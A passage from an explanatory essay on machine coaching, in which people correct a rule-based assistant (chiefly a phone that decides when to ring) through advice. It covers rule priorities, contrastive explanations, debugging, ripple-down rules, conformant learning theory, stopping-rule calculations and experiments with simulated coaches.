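| 1 | Penguin | none | Penguins do not fly | Penguin rule only |
| 2 | Sparrow | none | Birds fly | Bird rule above penguin rule |
| 3 | Penguin | flies | Penguins do not fly | Penguin rule above bird rule |
| 4 | Sparrow | flies | none | unchanged |
| 5 | Penguin | does not fly | none | unchanged |

The coach meant the advice in round 2 for sparrows only, but the new rule also covers penguins and overrides the coach's first piece of advice. The mistake goes unnoticed until the next penguin appears. The coach then repeats the first piece of advice, and because the system already has that rule, it moves the rule to the top of the priority order.

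In the usual order the system also makes one mistake about a penguin, before the coach has given it the exception. The reverse order requires one extra piece of advice, and the mistake comes after the coach has explicitly warned against it. For example, if a phone's owner first forbids the spouse's calls at night and a week later says that the spouse may interrupt, the second instruction cancels the first, and a call from the spouse could wake the owner at 3 a.m.

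Ranking the newest advice highest treats the latest rule as an exception to the earlier ones. This is reasonable while the coach is reacting to mistakes, since a coach usually notices an exception only after a general rule has given a wrong answer. But if the coach states a general rule after its exceptions, the general rule will wrongly override them.

Lawyers have the same problem when statutes conflict, and *Argumentation and explanation in the law* lists three traditional principles for resolving it. *Lex posterior* prefers the later law, *lex specialis* the more specific one, and *lex superior* the one from the higher authority. Coaching uses *lex posterior*. *Lex specialis* would have preserved the penguin rule's priority, provided the system knew that every penguin is a bird. But *lex specialis* cannot rank r7 against r4, because "the spouse is calling" is neither more nor less specific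 than "at work and in a meeting".

Dietz and colleagues suggest recording a conflict between old and new knowledge as a dilemma, so that the system can resolve it later. In round 3, the system would then have abstained on the penguin instead of getting it wrong. But a correction might then have no effect. If r9 were unranked against r7, the assistant would abstain, and the phone would keep ringing at 3 a.m. even after the owner had explained the problem.

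That is a good reason to give the newest advice priority, as long as the coach knows which older advice it overrides. The system can detect a conflict as soon as it adds the rule. In round 2, it could prompt the coach to confirm whether "birds fly" is meant to cover penguins, and answering no would make the later correction unnecessary. Another safeguard is to check each new rule against stored past cases, as in ripple-down rules.

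### Why this and not that

The owner asked why the volume was not lower for the weekend call, so the question was about something that had not happened. With many why-questions, the speaker wants to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only one of the two. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the *fact* and what the questioner expected instead the *foil*.

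The right answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes this kind of question from one about two events that both happened, but in different situations. For example, an owner might ask why the phone silenced the call at 11:30 when it let one through at 8:30. The assistant then has to find what differed between the two calls, such as the meeting, rather than consider an alternative decision.

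Formal argumentation suits contrastive questions because the system has already compared the alternatives. Dietz and colleagues observe that the arguments for a conclusion explain why the system reached it, while the arguments that defend it against attack explain why the system did not reach a different one. After the owner has added r9, the assistant can explain why the phone stayed silent at 3 a.m. by saying that r7 was a reason to ring but r9 overrode it because of the hour. On the original Tuesday, it could only have said that no rule supported interrupting. If the policy already contains an argument for the alternative, as it does in the 3 a.m. case, the coach can move that argument up by repeating it, but otherwise the coach has to supply one.

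People often leave the foil unstated. In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021), the argumentation system can look for the foil among the arguments that conflict with the fact, because it records which arguments conflict. Its answer is whatever appears in both the reasons for accepting the fact and the reasons for rejecting the foil.

One example is adapted from a Netherlands Police program that identifies fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and an investigation that finds a suspicious web address leads to a finding of fraud. If the complainant withdraws the complaint, the first rule no longer applies. If someone asks why the program suspended that rule rather than finding the shop fraudulent, the answer is that the complainant withdrew the complaint, because the withdrawal is both the reason for the suspension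 and one of the reasons against a finding of fraud.

Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to guess the foil from the user's history. Their home automation program scores each rule on how likely the user was to expect it. A rule scores higher if the user wrote it, if it fires often, if the program has explained it before, or if its conditions resemble those of the rule that actually fired. For example, one rule turns on a fan when the room is above 25 degrees and someone is in it, and another turns on the air conditioning when both conditions hold and it is summer. The rules share two of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3. The program combines the scores and picks the rule closest to an ideal candidate.

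If the user expected something to happen and nothing did, the program names the unmet condition that kept the expected rule from applying. The assistant answered the question about the weekend call this way. Herbold and colleagues tried the program in four office scenarios, which showed that it runs but not how often it correctly guesses what a real user expected. Its scoring would suit a coached assistant, because an owner who wonders why their phone was silent at 3 a.m. is quite likely thinking of a rule they taught the assistant.

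*Argumentation and explanation in the law* instead defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal change to the facts, rules or priorities that would have removed the conclusion. In its example, pandemic rules require a lockdown, and one explanation is that people are not wearing masks. If they were, the rules would not imply that the disease spreads, and the lockdown would no longer follow.

For the Tuesday call, the factual version of this explanation is that the phone would have rung if the owner had not been in a meeting. The version about rules is more useful to a coach because it lists possible corrections. Deleting any one of r1, r2, r4 or r6, or adding r7, would have made the phone ring. These corrections are far from equally good. Without r1, for example, the original assistant could never again infer that its owner was at work. The coach still has to choose among them, and according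 to the paper, finding minimal revisions of rules and priorities is rather complex.

### When to coach

In Michael's example, the phone's owner can coach the assistant right after a call, later on request, or in a session arranged in advance. Right after a call, the owner remembers what happened but can correct only the mistakes they noticed. Everyone in the room notices a phone that rings too loudly, but the owner may not learn that the assistant wrongly silenced a call until their spouse mentions it.

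For systems that make many decisions, Michael proposes alternating between a *deployment phase*, in which the system decides without the coach, and a *development phase*, in which the coach examines a selection of those decisions and the reasons for them. If people can objectively establish which decisions were wrong, a certain number of wrong or critical ones can trigger the switch to development, and the coach then examines the reasons for only those.

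Reviewing only wrong decisions saves the coach a lot of work, but it misses decisions that were right for bad reasons. Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, imagines a driverless car that swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist. The passengers assume that it was avoiding the cyclist, but it swerved to celebrate the first anniversary of its manufacture. The review would never include this decision, so the coach should also look at a sample of correct ones.

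A scheduled review lets the coach teach general rules first and exceptions afterwards. Rerunning the remaining decisions after each piece of advice is also useful. If the assistant silenced five calls from the spouse in a week of meetings, r7 corrects all five, and the owner needs to explain the point only once.

Coaching that follows a decision comes too late to change it. Michael's example is a medical system that prescribes strong antidepressants to a patient with flu because the patient didn't smile during the examination. He also worries that people judge explanations less strictly after the decision has been made. If a program has cropped a black girl out of a school photograph, the reviewer may accept a convenient explanation to avoid admitting that the decision was biased.

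He would therefore prefer the machine to propose decisions with its reasons and a person to approve them before it acts, though he concedes that this is not always possible. It would be awkward for the phone assistant, which would have to interrupt the meeting to get approval.

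## Telling which errors advice can fix

A coach who reviews a decision has to judge separately whether the decision is correct (its functional validity) and whether the reasons for it are correct (its structural validity). In one of Michael's examples, a user is happy to turn the phone off at night but rejects the explanation that this will shrink their carbon footprint. In another, a user objects when the assistant advises against answering their spouse's latest message, until it explains that a virus is stealing data through fake messages. The second user was wrong about the decision, so it helps to hear the reason before treating a decision as an error.

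A wrong reason matters even when the decision is right, because the system will use it again. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical car in which a neural network reports what is on the road and rules decide what to do. One rule stops the car for a pedestrian or a red light. The network's training checks only whether the car stops when it should. Since pedestrians and red lights both require a stop, the training doesn't teach the network to tell them apart, and it may learn to report "red light" for either. The car then stops correctly every time, but if a passenger asks why it stopped for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason.

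Suppose someone then adds a sensible exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The next time a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the car registers a red light and no pedestrian, applies the exception and drives on. This advice has made a harmless mislabelling potentially fatal. A coach who saw the road and read the earlier explanation would have caught the false red light, but counting wrong stops would not have revealed it because there were none.

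### From a bad decision to its cause

Ehud Shapiro proposed a general way to trace such faults, called algorithmic debugging, in 1982. The user compares what a program concluded with what it should have concluded, and can ignore how it ran, as Caballero, Riesco and Silva explain in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives a version for if-then rules that requires only true-or-false answers from the user. In its example, a program wrongly concludes that a lamp is lit. The user works back from the lamp along the wiring until they reach a rule that names the wrong switch.

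The textbook's rules have no exceptions or priorities, so for coaching the procedure needs an extra step (the third below):

1. Ask for the argument behind the decision, including its facts. If the decision and the reason both turn out to be acceptable, stop.
2. If the system concluded something false, take the rule that produced the conclusion and check its conditions. If one of them is false, find out where that condition came from and check again. The search ends at a false fact, or at a rule whose conditions are all true and whose conclusion is false.
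3. If the system failed to conclude something true, check whether it had an argument for it that another argument defeated. If so, compare the two rules that clashed.
4. If it had no such argument, look for a rule that should have given the conclusion and find the condition that the system could not establish. Repeat the search for that condition. It ends at a missing fact or a missing rule.
5. If no rule the coach can state would repair the decision, look for a remedy other than advice.

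*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a session with TEIRESIAS that uses both kinds of search. MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely bacteria. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind *Pseudomonas*, which applied only if the bacterium's broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but objected that MYCIN should have known the category. MYCIN had two rules that might have established the category, one for meningitis in young infants and one for infections caught in hospital, and the expert agreed that neither should have applied to this patient.

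The expert therefore wrote a new rule, which inferred the category from the type of infection, the site of the sample and the bacterium's entry through the gut. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, all three mistakes were gone. The *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied, and another rule used the category to infer the two missing bacteria. Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, so the session shows how the search works, but not how often it succeeds with faults that arise by accident.

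The place where the search ends usually identifies the remedy:

| What the coach finds | Kind of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule gives a conclusion that should follow | Missing rule | Add the rule |
| A good general rule is wrong in this case | Missing exception | Add a narrower rule with priority |
| Two good rules clash and the wrong one wins | Wrong priority | Repeat the rule that should win |
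| A rule depends on something that doesn't matter | Irrelevant condition | Replace or delete the rule |
| A rule is true elsewhere but not here | Local difference | Override the rule locally |
| The owner simply wants something else | Personal preference | State the preference |
| A fact is false or missing | Wrong input | Repair the source of the fact |
| Two cases have the same recorded facts but need different decisions | Missing concept | Record something new |
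| The coach can do the task but not explain it | Unspoken skill | Learn from recorded behaviour |
| Many minor factors matter together | Weighing | Calculate a score for the rules to use |

The table leaves out errors that nobody notices, because the search for them never starts. The procedure also assumes that the coach answers correctly, so coaches who are mistaken or contradict each other need separate safeguards.

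### Errors that advice fixes well

The simplest error is a missing rule, like the one the owner supplied after the weekend trip. People often can't list such rules in advance, but they can find them more easily when they see a specific mistake. Davis contrasts two ways of questioning an expert. The first is to ask what a program should know about a patient. The second is to show the expert a mistake, along with all the facts and rules behind it, and ask what the expert knows that the program doesn't.

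Exceptions emerge in the same way. *Interaction with Expert*, a University of Texas teaching page, describes a program that diagnosed lung cancer in a 17-year-old with a persistent fever, headache and heart symptoms. She had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The physician agreed that her symptoms fit lung cancer but would never have expected it in someone so young. The remedy was new rules that excluded certain cancers in young patients.

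A policy can contain the right rule but give it the wrong priority, which can look like a missing exception. For example, the owner's permission for the spouse's calls may override an earlier ban on those calls at night. The owner wants both rules, so deleting either would be a mistake. The owner only has to repeat the ban so that it takes priority over the permission.

Irrelevant conditions are more likely in rules that a program has learned from data. If the spouse happened to call only in the mornings while the assistant was learning, it might allow only morning calls from the spouse to interrupt. This causes no wrong decision until the spouse calls one afternoon, but the owner can notice the condition earlier, in the assistant's explanation for letting a morning call through, and reply that the time of day doesn't matter. The assistant then needs the rule without that condition, and the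 owner can have the old one deleted. Deletion is enough if the whole reason is irrelevant, as when Michael's imaginary medical system prescribed antidepressants because a patient wasn't smiling.

Rule r1, under which Monday to Friday are not days off, is a general rule that is false in some places. In a country with a Friday and Saturday weekend, it causes two different errors. On Sundays, the assistant can't conclude that the owner is at work, so the phone rings at full volume in meetings. On Fridays, it wrongly concludes that the owner is at work and keeps the volume low. The owner has to add one rule that Sunday is not a day off and another that Friday is, and the second has to override r1. Every other owner in the country would have to do the same, so the developer could ship a local version instead.

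The owner is the authority on their personal preferences. Their advice about public holidays could be checked against a calendar, but nothing could prove them wrong about whether they want their spouse's calls to interrupt a meeting. Michael points out that a program learning from behaviour would need several reactions from the owner to identify which feature of the calls mattered. Advice can change the policy after the first mistake.

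### Errors that need another remedy

If the calendar still lists a meeting that a colleague, Anna, has cancelled, the phone will wrongly stay silent even if every rule is right. The owner should correct the calendar rather than advise the phone, "You may interrupt my meetings with Anna." That advice would fix this call but also let calls through during real meetings with her. If a neural network supplied the false fact, the developer may have to retrain it.

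Advice can fix more input errors if the developer is careful about what counts as a fact. "The calendar lists a meeting" is a safer fact than "in a meeting", which a rule can infer from it. If cancellation notices arrive by email, the owner can add an exception to that rule. An exception can't help if the assistant has no evidence of the cancellation.

Missing concepts are harder to recognise, but a clear test is to compare the facts recorded for two situations that require different decisions. A policy always gives the same answer for the same facts, so if the facts are identical, no rule can separate the situations. For example, an owner may want silence during difficult conversations but not casual ones, while the phone records only that two people are in a room. If the facts differ, the owner can define the concept with rules, as with the work trip. Otherwise the system needs a new sensor,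 a question to the owner or a trained detector. Davis also treated teaching TEIRESIAS new concepts as a separate task from teaching it new rules.

Some skills are easy to exercise but hard to describe. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) mentions flying aircraft and operating cranes, where researchers have used behavioural cloning, which trains a program on recordings of skilled operators. A coach who struggles to state a rule may still be able to advise on particular cases. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, experts are usually good at judging cases and poor at providing abstract knowledge. A crane operator may be able to say at what wind speed to stop work even if they can't say how they keep the load from swinging. The wind limit can be written as a rule, while controlling the swing is better learned from recordings.

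Judgements that weigh many small factors are also hard to correct by advice, even when people can state the factors. Suppose a blood sample gives ten results, and any three slightly abnormal ones together call for a different diagnosis. If each rule has to list its three results, the coach needs 120 rules. Priorities don't help, because Michael's system doesn't add up arguments. Ten weak reasons to ring the phone cannot override one higher-priority reason against it. MYCIN's numerical certainties handled this sort of evidence more naturally. A simple compromise is to count the abnormal results separately and supply the total as a fact, so that one rule can cover every case with three or more. If the factors have unequal weights, a statistical model can supply a score instead.

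### Errors nobody notices

Coaching depends on someone objecting to the system's mistakes, but an expert who trusts a system that is nearly always right will stop checking it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues) gives the possibly apocryphal example of a medical program that diagnoses pregnancy in a man because the laboratory results fit and nobody has told it that only women become pregnant. A trainee doctor would know less than the program but would realise that something was wrong.

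Their remedy, which they call prudence, is to warn the expert whenever a case differs from earlier ones. They built it on ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert corrects a wrong conclusion by adding a rule at the point where the reasoning went wrong. For each path through the rules, the system records every value that has occurred for each attribute, such as a patient's sex or the result of a blood test. For numbers, it records the range. If a new case follows the same path but has a value outside the record, the system prompts the expert to check its conclusion. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the system adds the new value to the record. If not, the expert adds a rule, and the system starts a new record for that rule with this case.

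The record includes attributes that no rule mentions. The man's sex triggers a warning because the rules ignore it and every earlier patient on that path was a woman. The developers have to leave out data unique to each case, such as identification numbers, or every case would cause a warning.

To test the method on thousands of cases, Compton and colleagues replaced the human expert with a set of rules that a learning algorithm had produced from the same data. A second system started with no rules and received the cases one at a time. Whenever its conclusion differed from the simulated expert's, it got a new rule, with conditions taken from the simulated expert's reasoning and limited where possible to features that distinguished the new case from the stored one. The researchers ran each experiment with the cases in four random orders.

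The largest collection had 21,822 sets of thyroid test results with 60 possible classifications. The others had 3,196 chess endgames and 958 final tic-tac-toe positions. In most runs, the system received a correction after every error, whether or not it had warned of the error. One run on the thyroid data was more realistic, because the system received corrections only for errors it had warned about.

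| Cases and method | Share of errors without a warning | Errors without a warning, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, all errors corrected | 8% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid, only errors with warnings corrected | 14% | 0.4% |
| Chess, all errors corrected | 19% | 0.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe, all errors corrected | 28% | 1.5% |
| Thyroid, one record per conclusion instead of per path | 52% | 1.4% |

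In the realistic run, the system was wrong in 2.8 percent of cases, counting from the start, when it had no rules. It gave unnecessary warnings in about 15 percent of cases. An expert would have had to check 17 or 18 percent of the cases instead of all of them, and roughly one warning in seven would have revealed a real error. That is worthwhile for a laboratory that would otherwise check everything. However, "error" here means only a disagreement between the system and the simulated expert, so any mistake they both made was not counted.

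In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The warnings caught every error, but about 40 percent of cases triggered unnecessary warnings. Compton and colleagues attribute the perfect record to the human expert, who wrote better rules than the simulated expert. The larger number of warnings may also have helped, since each warning is another chance to catch a mistake.

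The researchers examined the 47 errors missed in the thyroid run with all errors corrected, and nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result doesn't change a conclusion of "normal", but several together may. Each value had already occurred in some earlier healthy patient, so none caused a warning. Judgements that weigh many small factors are hard both to express as rules and to catch with this kind of warning. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, because the mark on one square means little without the others. Missed errors can also lead to more errors. In the realistic run, half of the errors without a warning occurred because the system had never received a rule it needed.

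Compton and colleagues suggested recording pairs of values, or whole combinations, which would catch more errors but cause more unnecessary warnings. To reduce these, they proposed letting the expert write a second set of rules for when a warning is unnecessary. For example, high levels of the hormone TSH indicate an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet recorded is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. They had not tested either idea. They also collected "credentials" for each rule, meaning how many cases it has handled and how often experts have corrected it. Users can then tell a new rule from one that has handled thousands of cases without correction.

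A phone assistant could use the same method. If all the calls it had silenced during meetings were from colleagues, it would silence the first family call and ask the owner afterwards whether that was right. It would have to record the type of caller, because recording individual numbers would trigger a warning for every stranger.

However, the last row of the table suggests that the method may work less well for machine coaching. The method missed most errors when it pooled the cases for each conclusion, because a value that was unusual for one rule might be common for another with the same conclusion. Michael's rules often rely on intermediate conclusions such as "at work", which several rules can supply. The assistant would therefore have to keep a record for each complete argument, and new advice could change which argument applies to an old case. Nobody knows whether the method would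 still work as well under these conditions as it did for thyroid tests.

### Where Michael would use coaching

Michael would use coaching where preferences vary between users, everyday tasks repeat, people can put their reasons into words and mistakes have no critical consequences. The first three conditions follow from the kinds of errors that advice fixes well. If all users want the same thing, having each of them teach it wastes effort. A correction is worth the effort only if a similar situation comes up again, so coaching is of little use to someone choosing a house. Coaching is also unsuitable for skills that people can't explain in words, such as a crane operator's feel for a swinging load.

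The condition about critical consequences excludes the most applications. A coach normally learns that a rule or exception is missing when the system makes a mistake, so the first mistake of each kind happens before the coach can correct it. That is acceptable when the mistake is a ringing phone, but not when it is a car driving into a pedestrian. A system can meet the conformance requirement and still draw objections in a small fraction of situations, regardless of harm, and those could include the fatal ones. Driverless cars and automatic prescribing are therefore poor candidates, even though Michael uses both to illustrate why reasons matter.

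Machine coaching can still be used in medicine if a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as Michael prefers. Experts used ripple-down rules to build PEIRS, a large system for interpreting pathology reports, while it was in routine use. With this method, people normally check all the output until the system performs well enough. If someone catches a mistake at that stage, they only need to spend some time correcting it.

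A domain can be unsafe even if most of the mistakes in it are trivial. If a phone silences a hospital's call about a dying parent, the mistake is critical, and no later advice can undo it. It therefore makes more sense to apply Michael's condition to individual actions than to whole domains. The owner can coach the assistant about colleagues and sales calls, while the developer keeps emergency calls outside the policy so that a missing rule or careless advice can't silence them.

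## Estimating how much advice is needed

To coach a phone assistant, its owner has to give it advice, and also review its decisions until they can trust that little is left to correct. Reviewing is usually more work. A few good rules may fix the assistant's mistakes within a week, but the owner finds this out only by checking many decisions that need no correction.

### Probably approximately correct learning

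Leslie Valiant published the standard theory for such estimates in 1984. It later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives examples drawn at random from some source and must find a rule that does well on further examples from the same source. "Approximately" means that the rule may be wrong in a small share ε of cases. "Probably" allows a small chance δ that the learner fails to find such a rule because its examples were unrepresentative.

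Suppose a phone records 20 yes-or-no facts about each call, and a single list of conditions determines whether it should ring. The list can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible lists. The learner gets a batch of calls labelled "ring" or "don't ring" and picks any list that fits them all.

A list that is wrong on more than 5 percent of calls has less than a 95 percent chance of fitting a random call. Its chance of fitting 487 in a row is below 0.95⁴⁸⁷, or about 1 in 70 billion. With 3.5 billion possible lists, the chance that any list this inaccurate fits all 487 calls is under 5 percent. So 487 labelled calls are enough for ε = δ = 5 percent, provided that one of the lists is right and that future calls come from the same source.

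### From correct answers to no objections

Michael kept ε, δ and the random source but replaced correctness with conformance. The system answers first, then receives any advice the coach has, and must find answers that the coach gives no advice on.

His Definition 4.1 treats the coach as a *feedback function* f. Given a context x and the system's answer y, f(x, y) is either a piece of advice or the special value "no advice". Every context must have at least one answer that draws no advice, which rules out a coach whom nothing could satisfy. A system h, which gives the answer h(x) in context x, is *(1 − ε)-approximately conformant* if

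Pr[ f(x, h(x)) ≠ "no advice" ] ≤ ε

for contexts x drawn at random from a source D.

A learning procedure is a *conformant learner* for a class of coaches if, for every coach in the class, every source D and every choice of ε and δ, it produces such a system with probability at least 1 − δ. It may draw contexts at random or choose them itself. It is *efficient* if its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of a context and the size of the coach's feedback function.

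How much a system can learn this way depends on what the advice contains. If the coach only supplies the right answer, the definition reduces to PAC learning. Michael argues that richer advice lets systems learn strictly more expressive structures. For example, a coach can state a rule that uses a concept such as "at work" to link the hour to whether a phone should ring. A learner given only labelled calls would have to guess that link, because the labels show only whether the phone should have rung.

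### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

According to Michael's Theorem 4.3, an efficient conformant learner exists for coaches who use his protocol of four objections, even if the system cannot choose its own cases. The theorem assumes that the coach has a fixed private policy. The coach must object whenever the protocol gives grounds for it, and only then.

The theorem also assumes that the coach's rules can be ranked in a single order of priority. This matters because the system ranks each new rule above those it conflicts with, so it always favors one of two conflicting rules. If a coach is undecided between two such rules and wants the system to abstain, each objection would only make the system switch to the other rule.

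The proof sketch describes the learner:

1. Start with no rules.
2. Draw a case at random, work out the accepted arguments and report their rules to the coach.
3. If the coach objects, delete the rejected rule, or add the missing ones above everything they conflict with.
4. Stop after m cases in a row without an objection.

A system that starts empty has only rules that its coach supplied, and it reports only rules that contribute to an argument. The coach therefore never deletes rules, and only adds them or moves them up. Each round is quick because the system can compute its accepted rules in polynomial time. Michael leaves the value of m to "standard PAC proof techniques". The sketch also gives no limit on how many corrections may be needed before the order of the rules settles.

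The second omission is more serious, as an example with the phone shows. The owner is on a long work trip, so the assistant counts them as at work day and night. Three of the owner's rules matter here, from lowest to highest priority: no interruptions in meetings (r4), the spouse may interrupt (r7), and not even the spouse may interrupt between midnight and six (r9). The assistant has all three but wrongly ranks r7 highest, so the phone rings when the spouse calls during a meeting that has run past midnight.

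The protocol now lets the owner object by citing either r9 or r4, since both are among the owner's reasons for silence. In the owner's policy, r9 defeats r7, and with r7 defeated, r4 applies again. If the owner cites r4, the assistant ranks it above r7, and the next afternoon it silences the spouse's call during a meeting. The owner then repeats r7, which returns to the top, above r9 as well, so the next call after midnight rings again.

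This can go on forever if the owner keeps citing r4 at night, whereas citing r9 once would fix both kinds of call. The learner in the sketch therefore needs a coach who names the rule that decides the case, though the protocol doesn't require coaches to do this. A different learner might work with less helpful coaches, but Michael does not describe one.

### When to stop

To work out m, suppose the coach would object to 5 percent of a policy's decisions. The chance that 59 random cases in a row draw no objection is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. After 59 random cases without an objection, the coach can therefore rule out an objection rate of 5 percent or more, with less than a 5 percent risk of being wrong.

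That is enough for one policy, tested once. But every correction produces a new policy, and with it another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If each of 20 successive policies had an objection rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one would pass 59 cases without an objection would be 63 percent.

The usual remedy is to divide the risk among the policies. With up to 100 policies and an overall risk of 5 percent, each may have a 0.05 percent chance of passing by luck, and the shortest run that achieves this is 149 cases. In general, for K policies,

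m ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − ε),

which is roughly (1/ε) ln(K/δ) when ε is small. At an overall risk of 5 percent, this gives:

| Objection rate to rule out | Run needed for one policy | Run needed for up to 100 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 |

Allowing for a hundred policies instead of one makes the required run of calls without an objection about two and a half times as long. Lowering the target objection rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent makes it about fifty times as long. An owner who gets ten calls a day would need about two weeks without an objection for the 5 percent target, eleven weeks for 1 percent, and more than two years for 0.1 percent. A run without objections therefore can't rule out a rare but disastrous mistake.

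The run of 149 is much shorter than the 487 labelled calls in the PAC example because the PAC learner chose among 3.5 billion lists after seeing the data. A coached policy is fixed before its test cases arrive, so the calculation has to account only for the policies actually tried. But every new policy needs a fresh run.

A coach who doesn't know in advance how many policies there will be can require a longer run of cases without an objection for each new policy. If the k-th policy is allowed a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)), the risks never add up to more than δ. The required run is then 72 cases for the first policy, 151 for the tenth and 239 for the hundredth.

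These figures assume that the coach examines the reasons in every case and catches everything they would object to. If a tired coach misses half of those problems, a policy with a true objection rate of 5 percent appears to have a rate of 2.5 percent. It then has a 22 percent chance of passing 59 cases without an objection, and the coach would need to examine 119 cases to bring that chance back under 5 percent.

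### When the cases are not random

A run without objections is evidence only about the source its cases came from. An owner who counts 149 calls during an August without meetings learns nothing about how the assistant handles meetings. The cases must also be independent. Ten calls in one afternoon from the same colleague about the same problem are closer to one case than to ten.

Difficult cases are good for teaching because they expose faults quickly, but the final run has to use ordinary cases to measure the objection rate in ordinary use. A practical method is to draw calls at random from the last few months of the log, leave out those that prompted advice, and run the current policy on the rest. This avoids testing only on a quiet week, though the log covers only the past.

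If the owner moves to night shifts, past decisions may be a poor guide to future objections. Suppose a fifth of the calls are now of a kind new to the assistant, and it gets them all wrong. A policy that drew objections to 5 percent of its decisions now draws them to 24 percent. Objections also rise if the calls stay the same but the owner changes their mind about them. In both cases the assistant can still take new advice, but the old run can no longer be used to estimate how often the owner will object.

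The assistant's own behaviour can also change the cases it meets, a complication that Michael leaves to future work. For example, a spouse whose calls never get through during meetings may stop calling at those times. The mistake then disappears from the log although nobody has corrected it, and the run of calls without objections gets longer.

### Experiments with simulated coaches

The stopping rule counts the cases to review, not the pieces of advice. In 2022, Markos and colleagues measured how much advice was needed, using algorithms as coaches. They expected human coaches to tire, and they gave two other reasons for not starting with people. First, most people aren't fluent in formal logic, and automatic translation of their advice was not yet reliable. Second, the researchers couldn't look up the policy in a person's head, so they would have had nothing to score the learner against.

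The 132 target policies were lists of one-step rules. Each rule used facts from a set of 20 yes-or-no facts to conclude "output" or "not output". For each policy, the researchers drew 1,000 random contexts, labelled them with the policy's answers and discarded those for which it gave no answer. They gave the coach 70 percent of the remaining contexts as examples and kept the other 30 percent to evaluate the learner. The learner started with no rules and went through another 500 contexts with the coach.

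They tried four kinds of coach. Two took their rules from a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The *full path* coach gave the whole path through the questions as a rule. The *short path* coach gave only an opening part of the path, but always enough to make the rule more specific than the learner's own reason.

The *forest* coach trained 20 trees, each on a tenth of the examples. From the trees that agreed with the majority, it chose the path that applied to the fewest examples. The *trial-and-error* coach, which had no model, started with a rule that listed every fact in the current context, tried dropping conditions, and kept changes that improved the learner's score on the examples.

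These are the average results on the contexts kept for evaluation:

| Coach | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 93% | about 3% | 4% |
| Short path | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Forest | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Trial and error | 80% | 19% | 1% |

The average share of wrong answers for the full path coach is zero in the paper's summary table, and the learner's accuracy is described in the text as effectively perfect. But the other two shares add up to only 97 percent, and the share of wrong answers ranges from 0 to 6 percent in the paper's breakdown by type of policy.

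These errors came from the coach. The learner agreed with the coach's own tree in 96 percent of cases and abstained in the rest. It had learned what it was taught, including where the tree differed from the target policy. A person who coaches from a mistaken view of the task should expect the learner to pick up their mistakes too.

An example tree in the paper shows why long rules are safer. The long rule uses a full path with three conditions (a, not b and not c) that leads to "not output". It covers 27 examples and is right on 23 of them. The short rule uses only the first two conditions and covers 41 examples, but is right on only 27. It lets the learner answer 14 more examples, but about a third of its 41 answers are wrong until the coach adds an exception. With the long rule, the learner abstains on those 14 examples until later advice covers them.

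The trial-and-error coach did badly for a different reason. It overfitted, meaning that it tuned its advice too closely to the examples it could see. Its learner was correct on 94 percent of those examples but on only 80 percent of the evaluation contexts. Human coaches could make a similar mistake if they judged their advice only by whether it fixed last week's calls.

Markos and colleagues concluded that around 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for relatively high performance. They based this on the stretch of coaching that at least half of the policies reached, and some policies took far more advice. So few pieces were enough partly because one rule covers many cases. In these random contexts, each fact was true half the time, so a rule with two conditions applied to a quarter of all contexts and one with five conditions to about 3 percent. The early, general rules settled most cases,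 and later advice became rarer and more specific. With both tree coaches, the learner's policy stayed smaller than the target, so one piece of advice often covered cases that took more than one rule in the target.

Some policies were harder to learn than others. The full path learner was correct on only 88 percent of cases when the target policy had long runs of rules with the same conclusion, and on only 89 percent when the target rarely switched between the two conclusions. The researchers had expected policies that rarely switch to be easier, because they are simpler, and could not explain the result.

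The figure of 10 to 20 is therefore weak evidence of how much advice a real phone assistant would need. Every context in the experiments was complete, whereas a phone often lacks a fact it needs. The policies also had no intermediate concepts such as "at work". The tree coaches gave advice only when the learner's answer differed from their own, so they never corrected a wrong reason behind a right answer. The experiments thus tested functional validity but not structural validity, which is a main reason for coaching.

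Above all, human coaches can get bored, forget what they advised or change their minds, unlike an algorithm. Markos and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether people would give advice in any of these ways, whether they would stay consistent over many rounds, and whether they would find coaching mentally undemanding.

### How hard coaching is for people

Michael expects the burden of giving advice to be light because of a 2011 theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. According to the theory, people can be careless with their own arguments because a listener will point out the weak ones, but they have to be careful with other people's arguments to avoid being misled.

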